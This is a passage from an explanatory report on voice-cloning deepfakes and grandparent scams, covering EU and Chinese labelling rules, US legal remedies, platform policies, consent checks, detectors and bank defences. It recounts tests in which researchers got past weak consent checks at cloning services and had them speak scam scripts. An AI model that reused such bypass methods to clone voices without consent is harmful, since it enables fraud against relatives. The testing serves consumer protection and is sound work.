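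The European Commission (2026) issued guidelines on 20 July that deal separately with satirical deepfakes. One of their examples, described by the law firm Bird & Bird, is a manipulated image that places a politician in a scene clearly meant to criticise policies he supported.

The important word is "evidently". A clone of a senator calling himself the ultimate crook would probably get the lighter treatment. The calm announcement about closing a local hospital might not, because someone who hears only the clip cannot tell that it is satire. This seems sensible, since subtle satire is more likely to mislead people, but it puts the heavier label on subtle jokes, which such a label is most likely to ruin.

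The rules took effect in stages:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Disclosure of new deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking by newly introduced systems | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking by systems already on the market | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems for making non-consensual intimate images | 2 December 2026 |

Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains why the dates caused some confusion. A regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but left almost all of Article 50 on schedule. Nobody has to go back and label deepfakes made before 2 August, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Breaking the transparency rules can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL notes.

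### China's audible label

China has required labels since 1 September 2025. Under its labelling measures, synthetic audio generally needs a spoken notice or a distinctive rhythm at the beginning, end or a suitable point in between. The accompanying technical standard uses the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". Providers must also record the file's origin in its metadata, and people who post synthetic material must declare it.

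The Chinese measures have no lighter rule for satire, but they let a user ask for a file without the audible label. The provider must first make clear that the user is responsible for labelling the file, and must keep a record of the request for at least six months. If a scammer used such a service, that record might help the police more than the label would have helped the victim.

### What Daniel and his grandmother could claim

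Daniel's main obstacle is that a scammer's call is private. The ELVIS Act, the NO FAKES Act and the Danish draft all apply only when someone makes the imitation available to the public, and playing a cloned voice to one grandmother over the phone probably doesn't do that. New York's law has no such requirement, but it covers only advertising and trade, and a court would have to stretch "trade" to include a scam call in which someone pretends to be in jail.

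An older rule may give Daniel a better claim. Courts in many American states let people sue someone who appropriates their name or likeness for his own benefit, and in some of those states the benefit need not be commercial. A caller who uses Daniel's identity to get $15,000 has benefited from it. Daniel would still have to find the caller and persuade the court that his likeness includes his voice.

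The consent laws are more useful if the scammer posts the fake publicly. If he posted a video in which "Daniel" begged strangers for bail money, Daniel could use the NO FAKES Act to demand its removal. The platform would also have to block matching copies, which could prevent losses. Daniel could also claim the scammer's profits, so he might receive money that a deceived viewer had sent.

Daniel's grandmother would have no claim of her own under the bill, whether the clone reached her by phone or online. Apart from special provisions for parents of minors and for record companies, only the person imitated or someone who has acquired the right can sue over a replica. She would have to rely on fraud law, the robocall rules or Daniel's willingness to help her.

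A disclosure rule will not protect relatives from scammers who clone voices. Announcing that the voice is artificial would end the call within seconds, and a caller who already risks years in prison for fraud will not do that to avoid a fine. If honest broadcasters and advertisers reliably label their clones, some listeners may even come to assume that an unlabelled voice is real.

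## What do toolmakers and platforms allow, and how do they enforce it?

A scammer who ignores labelling laws still needs a way to clone Daniel's voice. If he uses a commercial service, the company can refuse to clone the voice, reject his script or close his account. If he posts the result online, the platform can remove it. Companies can also set stricter rules than American legislatures can, because the First Amendment limits governments and not private businesses, so a service can refuse to clone a senator's voice for a satirist without violating anyone's constitutional rights.

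### Consent, deception or harm

By early 2024, ElevenLabs prohibited imitating private people without their consent, as well as anything intended to harm others, according to GZERO Media. Its Prohibited Use Policy, updated on 9 October 2026, covers the recordings customers upload, the speech they generate and what they do with it. Even a failed attempt to break the policy counts as a violation. Reviewers consider the context, including the purpose of the content. If they could find out who made a recording, they could in principle treat it differently depending on whether it came from the sister or the scammer.

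Google makes general AI models, and its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, last changed in December 2024, bans using them to facilitate illegal activities, which would include the bail call. It also bans impersonating people, living or dead, without explicit disclosure and in order to deceive. Daniel's sister isn't trying to deceive anyone, so this rule would allow the birthday sketch even without a label or Daniel's consent.

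Under YouTube's privacy guidelines, a person can ask for the removal of a realistic synthetic version of themselves. YouTube then considers whether viewers can identify the person, whether the video discloses that it is synthetic, and whether it contains parody, satire or something else of public interest. It also considers whether the video shows a well-known person doing something sensitive, such as committing a crime or endorsing a candidate. If a sketch shows a synthetic version of a senator taking a bribe, the parody is a reason to keep it but the depicted crime is a reason to remove it, and the guidelines don't explain how to weigh the two.

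The other rule, YouTube's *Impersonation policy*, prohibits unauthorised impersonation that may mislead viewers in a harmful way. One of its examples is passing off a fake speech as real by using an AI voice and false information about the video. Disclosing that AI made the video is "not a free pass", though reviewers consider whether it is a parody.

| Rule | Main question | What can help the maker |
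|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Did the person imitated agree, and is the purpose harmful? | Consent, or a harmless purpose and context |
| Google | Is the maker trying to deceive? | Explicit disclosure |
| YouTube, privacy | Did the person imitated agree to a realistic imitation? | Consent, parody, public interest and, to some extent, a label |
| YouTube, impersonation | Could the imitation mislead viewers harmfully? | Parody, but not a label alone |

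None of these questions is about whether the person addressed agreed to hear the imitation, which is what the American robocall rules depend on.

Other platforms have set different rules. TikTok's 2023 guidelines banned synthetic imitations of private individuals and allowed more latitude with public figures, except in endorsements, so they would have protected Daniel more than Bette Midler. In April 2025, X began requiring parody accounts to start their names with a word such as "parody" or "fake", although the court in *Novak* said that a parody does not need that kind of announcement.

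### Martin Luther King in Sora

OpenAI tried to build consent into its Sora app, which generated video with synchronised speech. *Sora 2 is here* (OpenAI, 2025) introduced the app on 30 September 2025. Users who wanted to appear in videos first recorded themselves, then chose who else could use their likeness, and could later withdraw that permission.

At launch, the app let users generate videos of dead historical figures without anyone's permission. Within weeks, people were making demeaning videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and his daughter Bernice King asked them to stop. In October, at the request of King's estate, OpenAI blocked further videos of him while it worked on its safeguards. The company acknowledged strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures, but said that public figures and their families should ultimately control how their likeness is used. It let other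 estates request the same block.

This gave the dead less protection than the living had, because an estate can object only once it knows about the videos. The block on King's likeness also removed serious videos along with insulting ones, because it covered all uses of his likeness, whatever their purpose. OpenAI closed Sora on 26 April 2026, before the arrangement could be tested with thousands of estates.

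### What a company can see

A company has up to three chances to stop a harmful imitation, and it knows something different at each.

| Point | What the company can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| A customer clones a voice | The sample, the customer's claim to have permission and perhaps proof that the speaker is present | What the customer will do with the clone |
| The clone speaks | The script and the account | Who will hear it and what they will believe |
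| Someone posts the result | The finished clip, its title and the channel | Private calls and messages |

The family emergency scam usually passes through only the first two. The scammer then phones the grandmother directly, so no social platform can examine the call.

### Asking for the speaker's consent

In March 2025 the American nonprofit Consumer Reports tested consent checks at six voice-cloning companies. Its researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice from existing audio with each company's product. Its report, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, concluded that four of the companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

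ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked researchers only to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to clone the voice, according to IT Brew (2025). Resemble AI required a live recording, but the researchers easily got around this. NBC Miami reports that only Descript had a somewhat effective check. It required users to record a specific consent statement, which is hard but not impossible to fake.

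The companies rank differently on identifying customers, which is a separate protection. Descript had the best evidence of the speaker's consent but little evidence of who was requesting the clone. Thomas Claburn of The Register reports that Descript, like Speechify, Lovo and PlayHT, opened accounts for anyone who provided a name and an email address.

The test used only one employee's voice and six products, but that was enough to establish whether a check existed and whether a determined person could defeat it. It was not designed to measure how many customers abuse the products. The employee presumably knew about the test, so the researchers probably told the truth when they ticked the box, but the four companies could not have known that.

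ElevenLabs has since described stronger protections. Its *Safety* page lists vetting of customers at sign-up, blocks on cloning celebrities and other high-risk voices, and verification for its Professional Voice Cloning tool. An earlier page describes a spoken check, called voiceCAPTCHA, meant to ensure that users of its high-fidelity tool can clone only their own voice. Neither page mentions such a check for the company's other cloning tools. The main gap that Consumer Reports found, that users could make a quick clone after only ticking a box, may therefore remain.

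Speechify appears to have added a check that does very little. In July 2026, students at UCLA's law school prepared the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which asks the FTC and state attorneys general to act against the company. By then Speechify was asking customers to read out a script, but the testers found that the software did not verify what they read and that customers could skip the step. Opening an account required only an email address. The testers cloned the voices of a private person and a public figure who had not licensed his. They also used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to repeat the message from the New Hampshire robocall of two and a half years earlier.

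Speechify advertised its cheapest plan with cloning at $19 a month, but the complaint alleges that the company charges for a full year at once. That comes to $228, not much more than the $150 Steve Kramer paid the magician. The complaint doesn't include Speechify's side, but it describes the tests in enough detail for a regulator to repeat them.

A working spoken check would stop a stranger who had only Daniel's holiday video. It would also stop Daniel's sister unless he helped her. That requirement would be inconvenient for a surprise sketch, but it is roughly what Kirkpatrick thinks she owes him. The check would not stop Daniel from lending his own voice to a fraud. It would be hardest on people who can no longer speak and have only old recordings of themselves, because they could not read out the statement. A company that required the check of everyone would need another way to confirm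 these people's identity.

### Voices nobody may clone

After the Biden robocall, ElevenLabs added a list of "no-go" voices. GZERO Media reports that the February 2024 change ruled out imitations of candidates for president or prime minister in the United States and Britain. Unlike a ticked box, a list like this doesn't depend on what the customer claims.

The list also blocks both parody and fraud. Judge Mendez protected Christopher Kohls's video of Kamala Harris, but a satirist who wanted to make a similar one would have to find a company without such a list or hire an impressionist. This hurts political comedy, though less than a legal ban would, since other tools remain available. The list doesn't protect Daniel, because no company could list everybody's grandson, and trying would require a recording of each of them.

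### Reading the script

After a customer clones a voice, the company can check the scripts the customer enters. ElevenLabs uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to look for violations. The Consumer Federation of America found no working filter at Speechify. The Federation's testers entered several scripts based on known scams, including a grandchild's plea for bail money, and the software spoke all of them.

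A filter could easily catch that plea, but it would probably also catch the sister's sketch, which contains the same words. The company could have a person review doubtful scripts, and the stolen birthday cake would be a useful clue. A scammer who splits the plea into short, innocent-sounding sentences would give the reviewer fewer clues.

Filters can penalise legitimate users by mistake. Joyce Esser, a British woman with motor neurone disease, used ElevenLabs to recreate her voice from old recordings and spoke by typing, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Woman Made Her AI Voice Clone Say 'Arse.'* (2025), which quotes MIT Technology Review. ElevenLabs warned her about her language after she typed one sentence telling somebody to "get your arse in gear" and another mentioning her knickers. A representative told her the company would dismiss the warning, but it banned her the next day.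 It later restored her account, according to Vice's *Disabled Woman's AI Voice Clone Was Banned*, though Esser said she still did not know why she had lost it.

Esser had consented to the clone of her own voice, and her listeners knew who was speaking, so her joke was harmless by every test in the earlier comparison of the sketch and the scam. Losing an account for a day would interrupt a podcaster's work, but it left Esser without her voice. Patients also have more to fear from scanning, because the scripts the company checks are their private conversations.

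ElevenLabs acknowledges that its safeguards sometimes block honest users and miss dishonest ones. Customers can now appeal penalties, and the company promises to explain how when it notifies them of one.

### Tracing a recording to an account

The robocall also shows what a company can do after it has missed a fraud. Fortune (2024) reported that after the security firm Pindrop cleaned up the audio, ElevenLabs' classifier gave an 84% match with ElevenLabs' technology. The company suspended the account responsible within a week of the calls, but thousands of voters had already received the message.

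Tracing requires a recording. A robocall to thousands of people is likely to leave one behind, but a call like the one to Deborah Del Mastro is not. Tracing also requires an account that leads to a real person. If customers can register under invented names, the company may trace a clip to an account and find only a disposable email address. An identity check at sign-up would therefore help police investigate more than it would protect victims, though the prospect of being identified might deter some people.

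ElevenLabs' chief executive, Mati Staniszewski, said in an interview quoted by Fortune that 99% of the uses the company saw were positive. Five of its 40 employees worked on moderation. Even if he was right, a service with a million customers would have 10,000 to worry about if the remaining 1% of uses came from 1% of customers.

### Finding a face among new uploads

Platforms used to rely mainly on people to find and report imitations of themselves, but YouTube now has a tool that searches for them. The tool expanded from a pilot in 2025 to politicians and journalists in March 2026 and to all creators aged 18 and over in May, though not in every country (Rijo, 2026, *Likeness detection*).

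A creator submits government identification and a short video of their face, from which YouTube calculates a template, a mathematical description of the face. The system compares each new upload with the templates once and does not search older videos. The creator then reviews the matches and can ask for removal on privacy or copyright grounds, or leave the video up.

YouTube warns that its likeness detection tool can flag genuine footage of a creator, such as clips reused by other channels, and can miss synthetic videos, which the creator then has to report manually. The tool at first matched only faces. In September 2026 YouTube added voice as an extra layer to make the matches more accurate (Macdonald, 2026, *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*). On 4 December it began rolling out a separate search for AI copies of participating artists'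 singing voices (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*).

The singing tool came too late to help at least one well-known rapper, Eminem. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Someone AI-Generated a Completely Fake Eminem Song and It's Going Viral* that "I'm Back", a 12-minute synthetic track imitating his voice, spread widely on YouTube in September. A bad imitation can evidently reach a large audience before anyone removes it.

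Daniel could enrol if he had a YouTube channel, but few people will hand over identification and a face scan in case somebody imitates them. Without enrolling, he could still complain about a video he found himself. His sister and grandmother generally could not complain for him under the privacy rule, because YouTube accepts such complaints only from the person imitated or a legal representative. It makes exceptions when the person imitated is a child, is vulnerable, has no internet access or has died. His relatives could report the video as impersonation instead.

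### Who decides that it is a joke?

A match does not automatically lead to removal, and Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026) reports that a request does not guarantee it either. YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* promises to preserve parody and satire, even when they criticise world leaders.

The tool still makes satire easier for its targets to find. A politician who enrols gets a list of videos that may contain a synthetic version of his face and can filter it by number of views, so the most popular sketches are among the easiest to spot. Previously, he or his staff had to come across a sketch before they could object to it.

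Since August 2026 a complaint can also become a "likeness claim", which can block a video from view completely. Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*, lists the grounds on which an uploader can dispute one:

- The person imitated gave explicit consent.
- The video is parody, satire or in the public interest.
- Nobody altered the recording or made it with AI.
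- The person named does not appear in it.

The last two are questions of fact, and the first needs a document. Deciding whether a video is parody takes judgement, and YouTube has not said how long a review takes or whether a person always does it. In November 2025, creators complained that YouTube had rejected other kinds of appeal within minutes. A few minutes may be enough to confirm that a claim identifies the wrong man, but it is little time to decide whether a deadpan announcement about a hospital is satire.

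A likeness claim on YouTube doesn't count as a strike against the channel, so a satirist who loses one dispute is no closer to losing the channel. But labelling a video isn't enough to defend it. YouTube has not published how many disputes succeed, so nobody outside the company can tell how often it blocks lawful jokes.

Platforms sometimes remove parody by mistake. In 2020 a YouTube channel called Vocal Synthesis posted openly synthetic recordings in which the rapper Jay-Z appeared to recite Hamlet's "To be, or not to be". His company, Roc Nation, objected that the videos used AI to impersonate him and demanded their removal on copyright grounds. Hardly anyone could have thought the recordings were real, but YouTube took them down and restored them only after deciding that the demands were incomplete.

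### Models that anyone can download

All of these checks rely on a company controlling access to the software. Some developers release their models for anyone to download. One is the Qwen Team, whose system can clone a voice from three seconds of audio. Someone who runs such a model on their own computer needs no account, and no reviewer sees the script. A competent user can also remove any consent check the developer builds into the program.

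Checks on commercial services can still stop some impersonators. Kramer's magician used a commercial service, and someone who wants to frighten one family may not bother to install a model. A gang that already employs call-centre staff, money launderers and cash collectors could probably find someone to run a downloaded one. Stricter commercial services would therefore be more likely to stop amateurs than organised criminals. Some satirists would also switch to downloadable models to avoid lists of forbidden voices.

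### Should the toolmaker pay?

Consumer Reports argues that selling voice cloning with minimal safeguards may already break consumer protection law. The Consumer Federation of America has made this argument in detail against Speechify. American law treats a business practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The grandmother's case easily meets the first two conditions. She may never have heard of Speechify, so she could not have chosen a more careful company.

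The third condition is more contestable because voice cloning has large benefits, especially for patients. But regulators would be judging the lack of a consent check rather than voice cloning as a whole, so they should compare cloning with a working check to cloning without one. Omitting the check offers honest customers little except convenience.

The federation also accuses Speechify of deception for presenting the script as a safeguard when it verifies nothing. This is the stronger claim because a regulator could establish it by testing the product, without tracing any particular fraud to the company. The experience of Del Mastro and other victims suggests that tracing one would be very difficult.

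Speechify might invoke Section 230, a federal law that generally prevents courts from treating online services as the publisher of material that other people provide. The federation replies that a cloning service helps create the material because its software produces the voice that speaks the customer's typed words. That argument is persuasive when someone fakes a relative's voice, since the voice is much of what makes the words believable. A court could still decide that the lie itself came from the customer.

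There are good reasons to limit such liability. Like platforms under the NO FAKES Act, companies would have an incentive to be overcautious, and they might block more customers like Esser. If the cost drove the largest services to close, determined scammers could still use downloadable models, but patients would have fewer companies to help them. These objections are much weaker if companies only have to run a consent check that works than if they have to compensate every victim.

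### What must a company know?

The dispute between those two duties is largely about what a supplier must know to be liable. The FTC's stalled proposal would have required only "reason to know." A Minnesota law on a different kind of imitation goes further. Passed almost unanimously in 2026, it bans technology that makes fake nude images of real people and holds companies strictly liable, so the state does not have to prove that they knew or intended anything. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 each time a company allows someone to use its service this way, as Kosseff (2026) explains in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*.

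Elon Musk's company xAI sued shortly before the law was due to take effect on 1 August, arguing that it violates the First Amendment, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Jeff Kosseff Interviewed by MPR News About Musk Lawsuit Against Minnesota* (2026). The Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* responds that legislatures can act against tools that spread such images. By November the case had reached the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota. Kosseff thinks the court may settle what state of mind the First Amendment requires before a state can hold an AI company liable.

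The U.S. Supreme Court explained why knowledge matters for free speech in *Smith v. California* (1959), when it overturned a bookseller's conviction under a rule that punished shops for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what the books contained. To protect themselves, booksellers would have sold only books they had inspected, and customers would have lost access to many lawful ones. A cloning company under strict liability would have a similar reason to refuse any script it had not checked, including most comedy.

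The comparison is imperfect because a bookseller doesn't write the books, while an AI company designs, and can change, the software that produces the image or voice. Even if that difference persuades the Eighth Circuit, the result might not carry over to voices. A tool that undresses people in photographs without their consent has hardly any innocent use, so a company that offers one can predict the harm without knowing anything about the customer. But a request to clone a voice could come from Daniel's sister, a patient or a scammer.

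A standard based on knowledge would not excuse a company that avoids learning about problems, because regulators and researchers can notify it of them. A company may not know which of its customers is planning to defraud someone's grandmother, but once testers have shown it that its consent check accepts anybody, it can hardly claim not to know that the check doesn't work.

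## What stops the fraud without stopping the joke?

A working consent check can keep a stranger from cloning Daniel's voice on a commercial service, but not with a model downloaded to a home computer. His grandmother therefore needs defences that still work once a clone exists, and they should interrupt the bail call without blocking the birthday sketch. She can check who is calling, her phone company can check the number or the audio, and her bank can question the payment.

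### Hanging up and calling Daniel

The simplest defence is to hang up and call Daniel on a number she already has. This works however good the clone is, because a scammer who can copy Daniel's voice ordinarily can't answer his phone. USPS has warned that a faked caller ID can show the grandchild's real name, so she should choose the number from her contacts instead of redialling.

The FTC repeated the advice to pause and verify in a November 2026 alert about "grandkid" scams. According to CyberSec24's *FTC Warns Families About Grandkid Emergency Scams* (2026), the alert describes callers who ask for money for bail or car repairs and who take family details from social media. It also warns that scammers can fake video, so seeing "Daniel" on a screen is no substitute for calling him.

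Sometimes Daniel will not pick up, and scammers prepare for that. They told Sharon Brightwell that the police had her daughter's phone. The FTC (2023) recommends calling another family member as well. The grandmother could also look up the number of the police station or jail and ask whether Daniel is there. If nobody answers, she still has no reason to pay the caller.

Panic is a harder problem. Deborah Del Mastro knew her daughter's number, but the caller had convinced her that her daughter would die if the connection was lost. Telling someone in that position to hang up doesn't help much. But someone else can call the relative from another phone while the first call continues, and Jennifer DeStefano's husband established within five minutes that their daughter was safe. Families could agree in advance that whoever is not on the line calls the missing relative before doing anything else.

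Calling back hardly affects harmless imitators. It has no effect on a sketch and would only end the sister's prank call early. It also works for a patient who speaks through a synthetic voice, because the patient can answer the phone and confirm the request.

### Code words and personal questions

A code word works because a clone copies how Daniel sounds but not what he knows. The recommendation to choose one comes from CyberSec24, not from the FTC alert it summarises.

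There is little evidence on how many families have a code word, or how many could recall it in an emergency. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (Oommen and Sharma, 2026), an interview study of how blind and low-vision people prove their identity to American government services, describes one family that adopted the idea. A participant said that callers had used AI-generated voices to fake family emergencies in calls to older people she knew, and that a neighbour had lost $15,000. The participant's family then chose code words, without guidance from any institution.

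Code words may be especially useful to people who cannot see, because they don't require a camera. Another participant pointed out that facial checks are often inaccessible to blind people, which leaves them relying on the voice, "precisely the channel most vulnerable to AI-driven attack". The same participant had stopped answering calls from unknown numbers. That blocks many scammers, but it would also block a hospital, or Daniel calling from a borrowed phone after a real accident.

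A relative may struggle to remember a code word a year after choosing it, with a sobbing voice on the line. The real Daniel might forget it too, particularly if he has just crashed his car. A sensible rule is to call back if the code word is missing, rather than refuse to help, so that forgetting it only delays help by a few minutes. The family should also replace the word once anybody has said it to a stranger.

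A personal question needs no preparation. AARP tips reproduced by Crimewatch suggest asking, for example, for the name of the grandchild's first pet. But that answer could be on Daniel's social media page, and callers in Connecticut knew the ethnic nickname a grandson used for his grandmother. The participant whose family chose code words gave false answers to official security questions because the true ones could appear in obituaries or public databases. Oommen and Sharma observe that people who forget their invented answers can lock themselves out.

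Unlike a government website, the grandmother can invent a new question during the call. She could ask what Daniel ate at her house last Sunday. Asking who stole the birthday cake would be less useful if a guest had posted the sketch, because the caller might have seen it. The caller can still avoid any question by sobbing or passing the phone to a "lawyer", so the grandmother should treat an evasion as a wrong answer.

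### Warning people about cloned voices

Researchers at Abertay University in Scotland tested whether short messages could make people less likely to mistake AI voices for human ones. Neil Kirk, who led the work, suspected that many people think voice software cannot handle regional speech, and so take a local accent as proof that a speaker is human. In two experiments with 300 Scottish participants, those who read that AI can convincingly reproduce Scottish accents and dialects became significantly less inclined to call the voices human, according to Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud*. Messages about the risk of scams had little effect unless they also included this information.

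The messages did not improve participants' ability to tell human voices from synthetic ones (d′). Participants mistook fewer clones for humans because they had become more suspicious, and that kind of suspicion extends to real people.

Whether this is an improvement depends on what the listener does next. If the grandmother becomes suspicious and calls Daniel, she loses a few minutes if the caller was genuine and may save thousands of dollars if he was not. If she hangs up and does nothing, and the caller was Daniel, he may spend the night in jail. Kirk proposes that banks and phone companies add such messages to their fraud alerts. The messages would be more useful if each ended with an instruction to call the relative back. The experiments measured judgements about voices, so they cannot show whether the messages would have stopped anyone from paying.

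Training makes people only slightly better at recognising fake voices. In Müller and Choong's online game, which revealed the right answer after every clip, players scored 67% in their first five rounds and 71% after more than 15. Their scores stopped rising after about 20 rounds. Some of that gain may have come from weaker players giving up. Sun and colleagues describe a short course that taught undergraduates to listen for pitch, pauses and breathing. It helped them mainly with clips they had been unsure about. Few grandmothers will practise on 20 clips, and a gain of four percentage points would not make it safe for them to judge a caller by voice alone.

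Awareness messages do little harm to parody and may even help it, because people who know how good voice clones have become are less likely to take a senator's voice as proof that the senator is speaking.

### Checking the number

American phone companies use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to make caller ID harder to fake. The caller's phone company attaches a digital signature showing how confident it is that the caller may use the displayed number, and the recipient's phone company checks the signature. In principle, the recipient's company can then warn the grandmother or block the call when somebody abroad displays Daniel's number.

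The signature is only as reliable as the company that provides it. Lingo Telecom, which carried the fake Biden calls, gave them the highest level of confidence even though Steve Kramer had no right to use the number. It paid $1 million in 2024 to settle with the FCC. Signatures can also get lost when a call crosses older equipment. Even a correct signature verifies only the number and doesn't identify the speaker, so a scammer can pass the check by renting a local number.

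*CallShield*, a research proposal from January 2026, would authenticate callers through the call's audio. *Robocalls* (2026) reviews an assistant that asks callers to identify themselves before the phone rings. The assistant, which is about 93% accurate, tries to tell whether the caller is a human or a robocaller, even if the number or voice is disguised. A human scammer could answer its question and then switch to a cloned voice, and a patient who speaks with a synthetic voice might have trouble getting through.

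Authenticating caller numbers applies only to phone calls, so it does not affect sketches, podcasts or videos. It could expose a prankster who displays someone else's number, but hardly any jokes require that.

### Software that listens for a clone

To protect the grandmother, a detector has to produce a result while she is still on the phone. *SENTRY* (2026) notes that the money would be gone by the time anyone could analyse a recording.

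Some detectors now perform extremely well on clean recordings. The company Podonos runs a benchmark of 4,524 short English clips, half of them real and half produced by about 25 voice systems, and keeps the correct answers secret. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), who work for the detection company Neural Defend, report in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* that two of the company's models had the best results in October 2026, with three mistakes each. Podonos calculated the scores, but Neural Defend ran the models itself and submitted the answers, as most commercial entrants now do.

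Detectors vary widely in accuracy. Hive's missed 30.5% of the synthetic clips, and Reality Defender's wrongly flagged 53.7% of the real clips it accepted. Nine of the 11 models that anyone can download were right between 48% and 63% of the time, when guessing would be right half the time. The main reason is probably their training data. Podonos' *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark* explains that the closest thing to a standard dataset dates from 2019, before today's cloning systems existed, and that detectors trained on it do not recognise the voices these systems produce.

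Newer detectors can also be less accurate on audio from particular types of generator. The detector Müller and Choong ran alongside their game was right 94.5% of the time overall, but only 83.7% of the time on systems that predict audio tokens one after another, the design King considers most important.

Phone lines make detection even harder. An ordinary phone call carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz and compresses the sound in that range, which can remove the traces a detector needs. Podonos has released versions of its clips that imitate phone calls, but as of its October release it had not published results for them. Near-perfect scores on clean clips therefore do not show how well the same detectors would work on the grandmother's phone. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that ordinary compression such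 as MP3 makes detectors moderately worse, and that newer compression based on neural networks makes them much worse.

Developers can make deepfake voice detectors more accurate by training them on more realistic sound. *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, a 2025 paper, describes passing fake speech through phone networks before using it for training. Compared with conventional training data, this improved accuracy by 39% in laboratory tests and 57% on a benchmark of real-world recordings. Realistic data helped more than a larger model did.

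Emotion may also make detectors less accurate. Chen and Koppisetti (2026), in *Too Emotional to Be Fake?*, tested seven detectors on speech whose emotion changed partway through, for example from calm to angry. They set each detector's threshold using speech with a steady emotion and kept it fixed. On one set of clips, the share of synthetic speech they missed rose by 9.7 to 25.3 percentage points. On another, false alarms on real speech rose by as much as 24.4 points. Detectors might therefore miss a clone that moves from panic to sadness, and might flag the real Daniel because he is frightened. All seven detectors were trained on the 2019 dataset, and several did poorly even when the emotion was steady, so better-trained ones may be less sensitive to emotion.

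### Why a good detector still raises mostly false alarms

Even an accurate detector has trouble with rare events. Suppose that 1 phone call in 10,000 uses a clone, and that a detector catches 95% of clones and wrongly flags 1% of real voices. These numbers are only illustrative. In a million calls:

- There are 100 clones, and the detector catches 95 of them.
- There are 999,900 real voices, and the detector flags 1% of them, or 9,999.

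If a detector correctly flags 95 calls that use a cloned voice and wrongly flags 9,999 that don't, it raises about 100 false alarms for each clone it catches. The chance that a flagged call uses a clone is 95 ÷ (95 + 9,999), or 0.9%. A grandmother who received these warnings would soon learn to ignore them.

This depends mostly on how often the detector flags real people, and catching more clones hardly changes it. The next table again assumes 1 clone in 10,000 calls and uses published error rates. The last detector listed led the DFBench (2025) leaderboard, which used different clips than Podonos did.

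| Detector | Real voices wrongly flagged | Clones missed | False alarms for each clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative example | 1% | 5% | 100 |
| Neural Defend, Podonos 2026 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 10 |
| Hive, Podonos 2026 | 2.4% | 30.5% | 240 |
| Pindrop, Podonos 2026 | 6.2% | 3.7% | 620 |
| Resemble AI, DFBench 2025 | 5.6% | 1.1% | 560 |

All of these detectors would probably do worse on phone audio. A company could make its detector less sensitive to reduce false alarms, but it would then miss more clones.

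The detector's warnings would be right much more often if it ran only on suspicious calls. Suppose it runs when a supposed relative calls from an unfamiliar number and urgently asks for money, and that 1 in 10 of those calls uses a clone. Out of 1,000 such calls, it would catch 95 of the 100 clones and wrongly flag 9 of the 900 real voices, so 91% of its warnings would be right. But an urgent request for money from an unfamiliar number is already a good reason to call Daniel, whatever the detector finds.

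A detector also identifies synthetic media whether or not it is fraudulent. It would flag a patient's synthetic voice and the sister's prank, but miss a hired actor or the human "lawyer" who does most of the talking. If a platform used a detector to remove videos automatically, satire that openly uses clones would be among the first content removed. A detector that privately informs the listener is easier to defend than one that blocks the call.

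Software can instead look for signs of fraud in the conversation. *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (Lee, Sul and colleagues, 2026) sorted 35,340 utterances by scammers into six tactics and tested whether models could predict, turn by turn, if a call was heading towards a demand for money or private information. This approach can catch a human scammer as well as a cloned voice, and a patient chatting to a friend would give it nothing to flag. But it would probably flag the sister's prank call, which uses a scammer's script. The 5,645 calls were synthetic and in Chinese, so the results may not carry over to real families. People might also object to software that follows their private conversations, even if it never sends them anywhere.

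### Marking synthetic speech when it is made

A watermark is a faint pattern that a cloning service adds to the speech it produces, and that people are not supposed to hear. A detector built to find that pattern can give a more certain result than one that searches for accidental traces. The pattern has to survive compression, background noise and editing, and on a phone line it must lie within the frequencies that the line carries.

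Watermarks interfere with parody less than audible labels do. The sister's sketch would sound the same with a watermark, and a podcaster would not have to interrupt a joke with an announcement. However, the EU requires a disclosure that people can notice as well as machine-readable marking.

Watermarks do much less against scams. A scammer chooses the cloning software and can remove the watermarking code from a downloaded model, so a missing watermark does not show that a voice is real. A watermark would help the grandmother only if her phone or phone company checked for it during the call. *Ultrasound Watermark* (2026) describes real-time watermarking on smartphones as a defence against voice scams. Like detectors, watermarks can identify synthetic speech but not whether the speaker intends fraud.

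### Slowing down the money

In every family emergency scam, the caller eventually asks for money. A bank employee who questions a frightened customer only has to get the customer to call the relative who is supposedly in trouble, and doesn't need to know whether the voice on the phone was real, cloned or acted.

Scammers know this, which is why Brightwell's "lawyer" told her not to tell the bank what the money was for. A trained cashier can treat a rehearsed answer as a warning sign and ask whether someone told the customer to keep the withdrawal secret. Shops can do the same at the gift card counter. CFPB's *Spoil your grandkids not scammers* points out that gift cards rarely help a person in real trouble. An on-screen warning is cheaper than a conversation, but a coached customer can quickly click past it.

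A delay counters the urgency that the scam depends on. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. That gives Daniel time to come home from work and answer his phone. But a bank may sometimes hold a genuine emergency payment, so the power makes more sense for unusual payments to new recipients than for every transfer.

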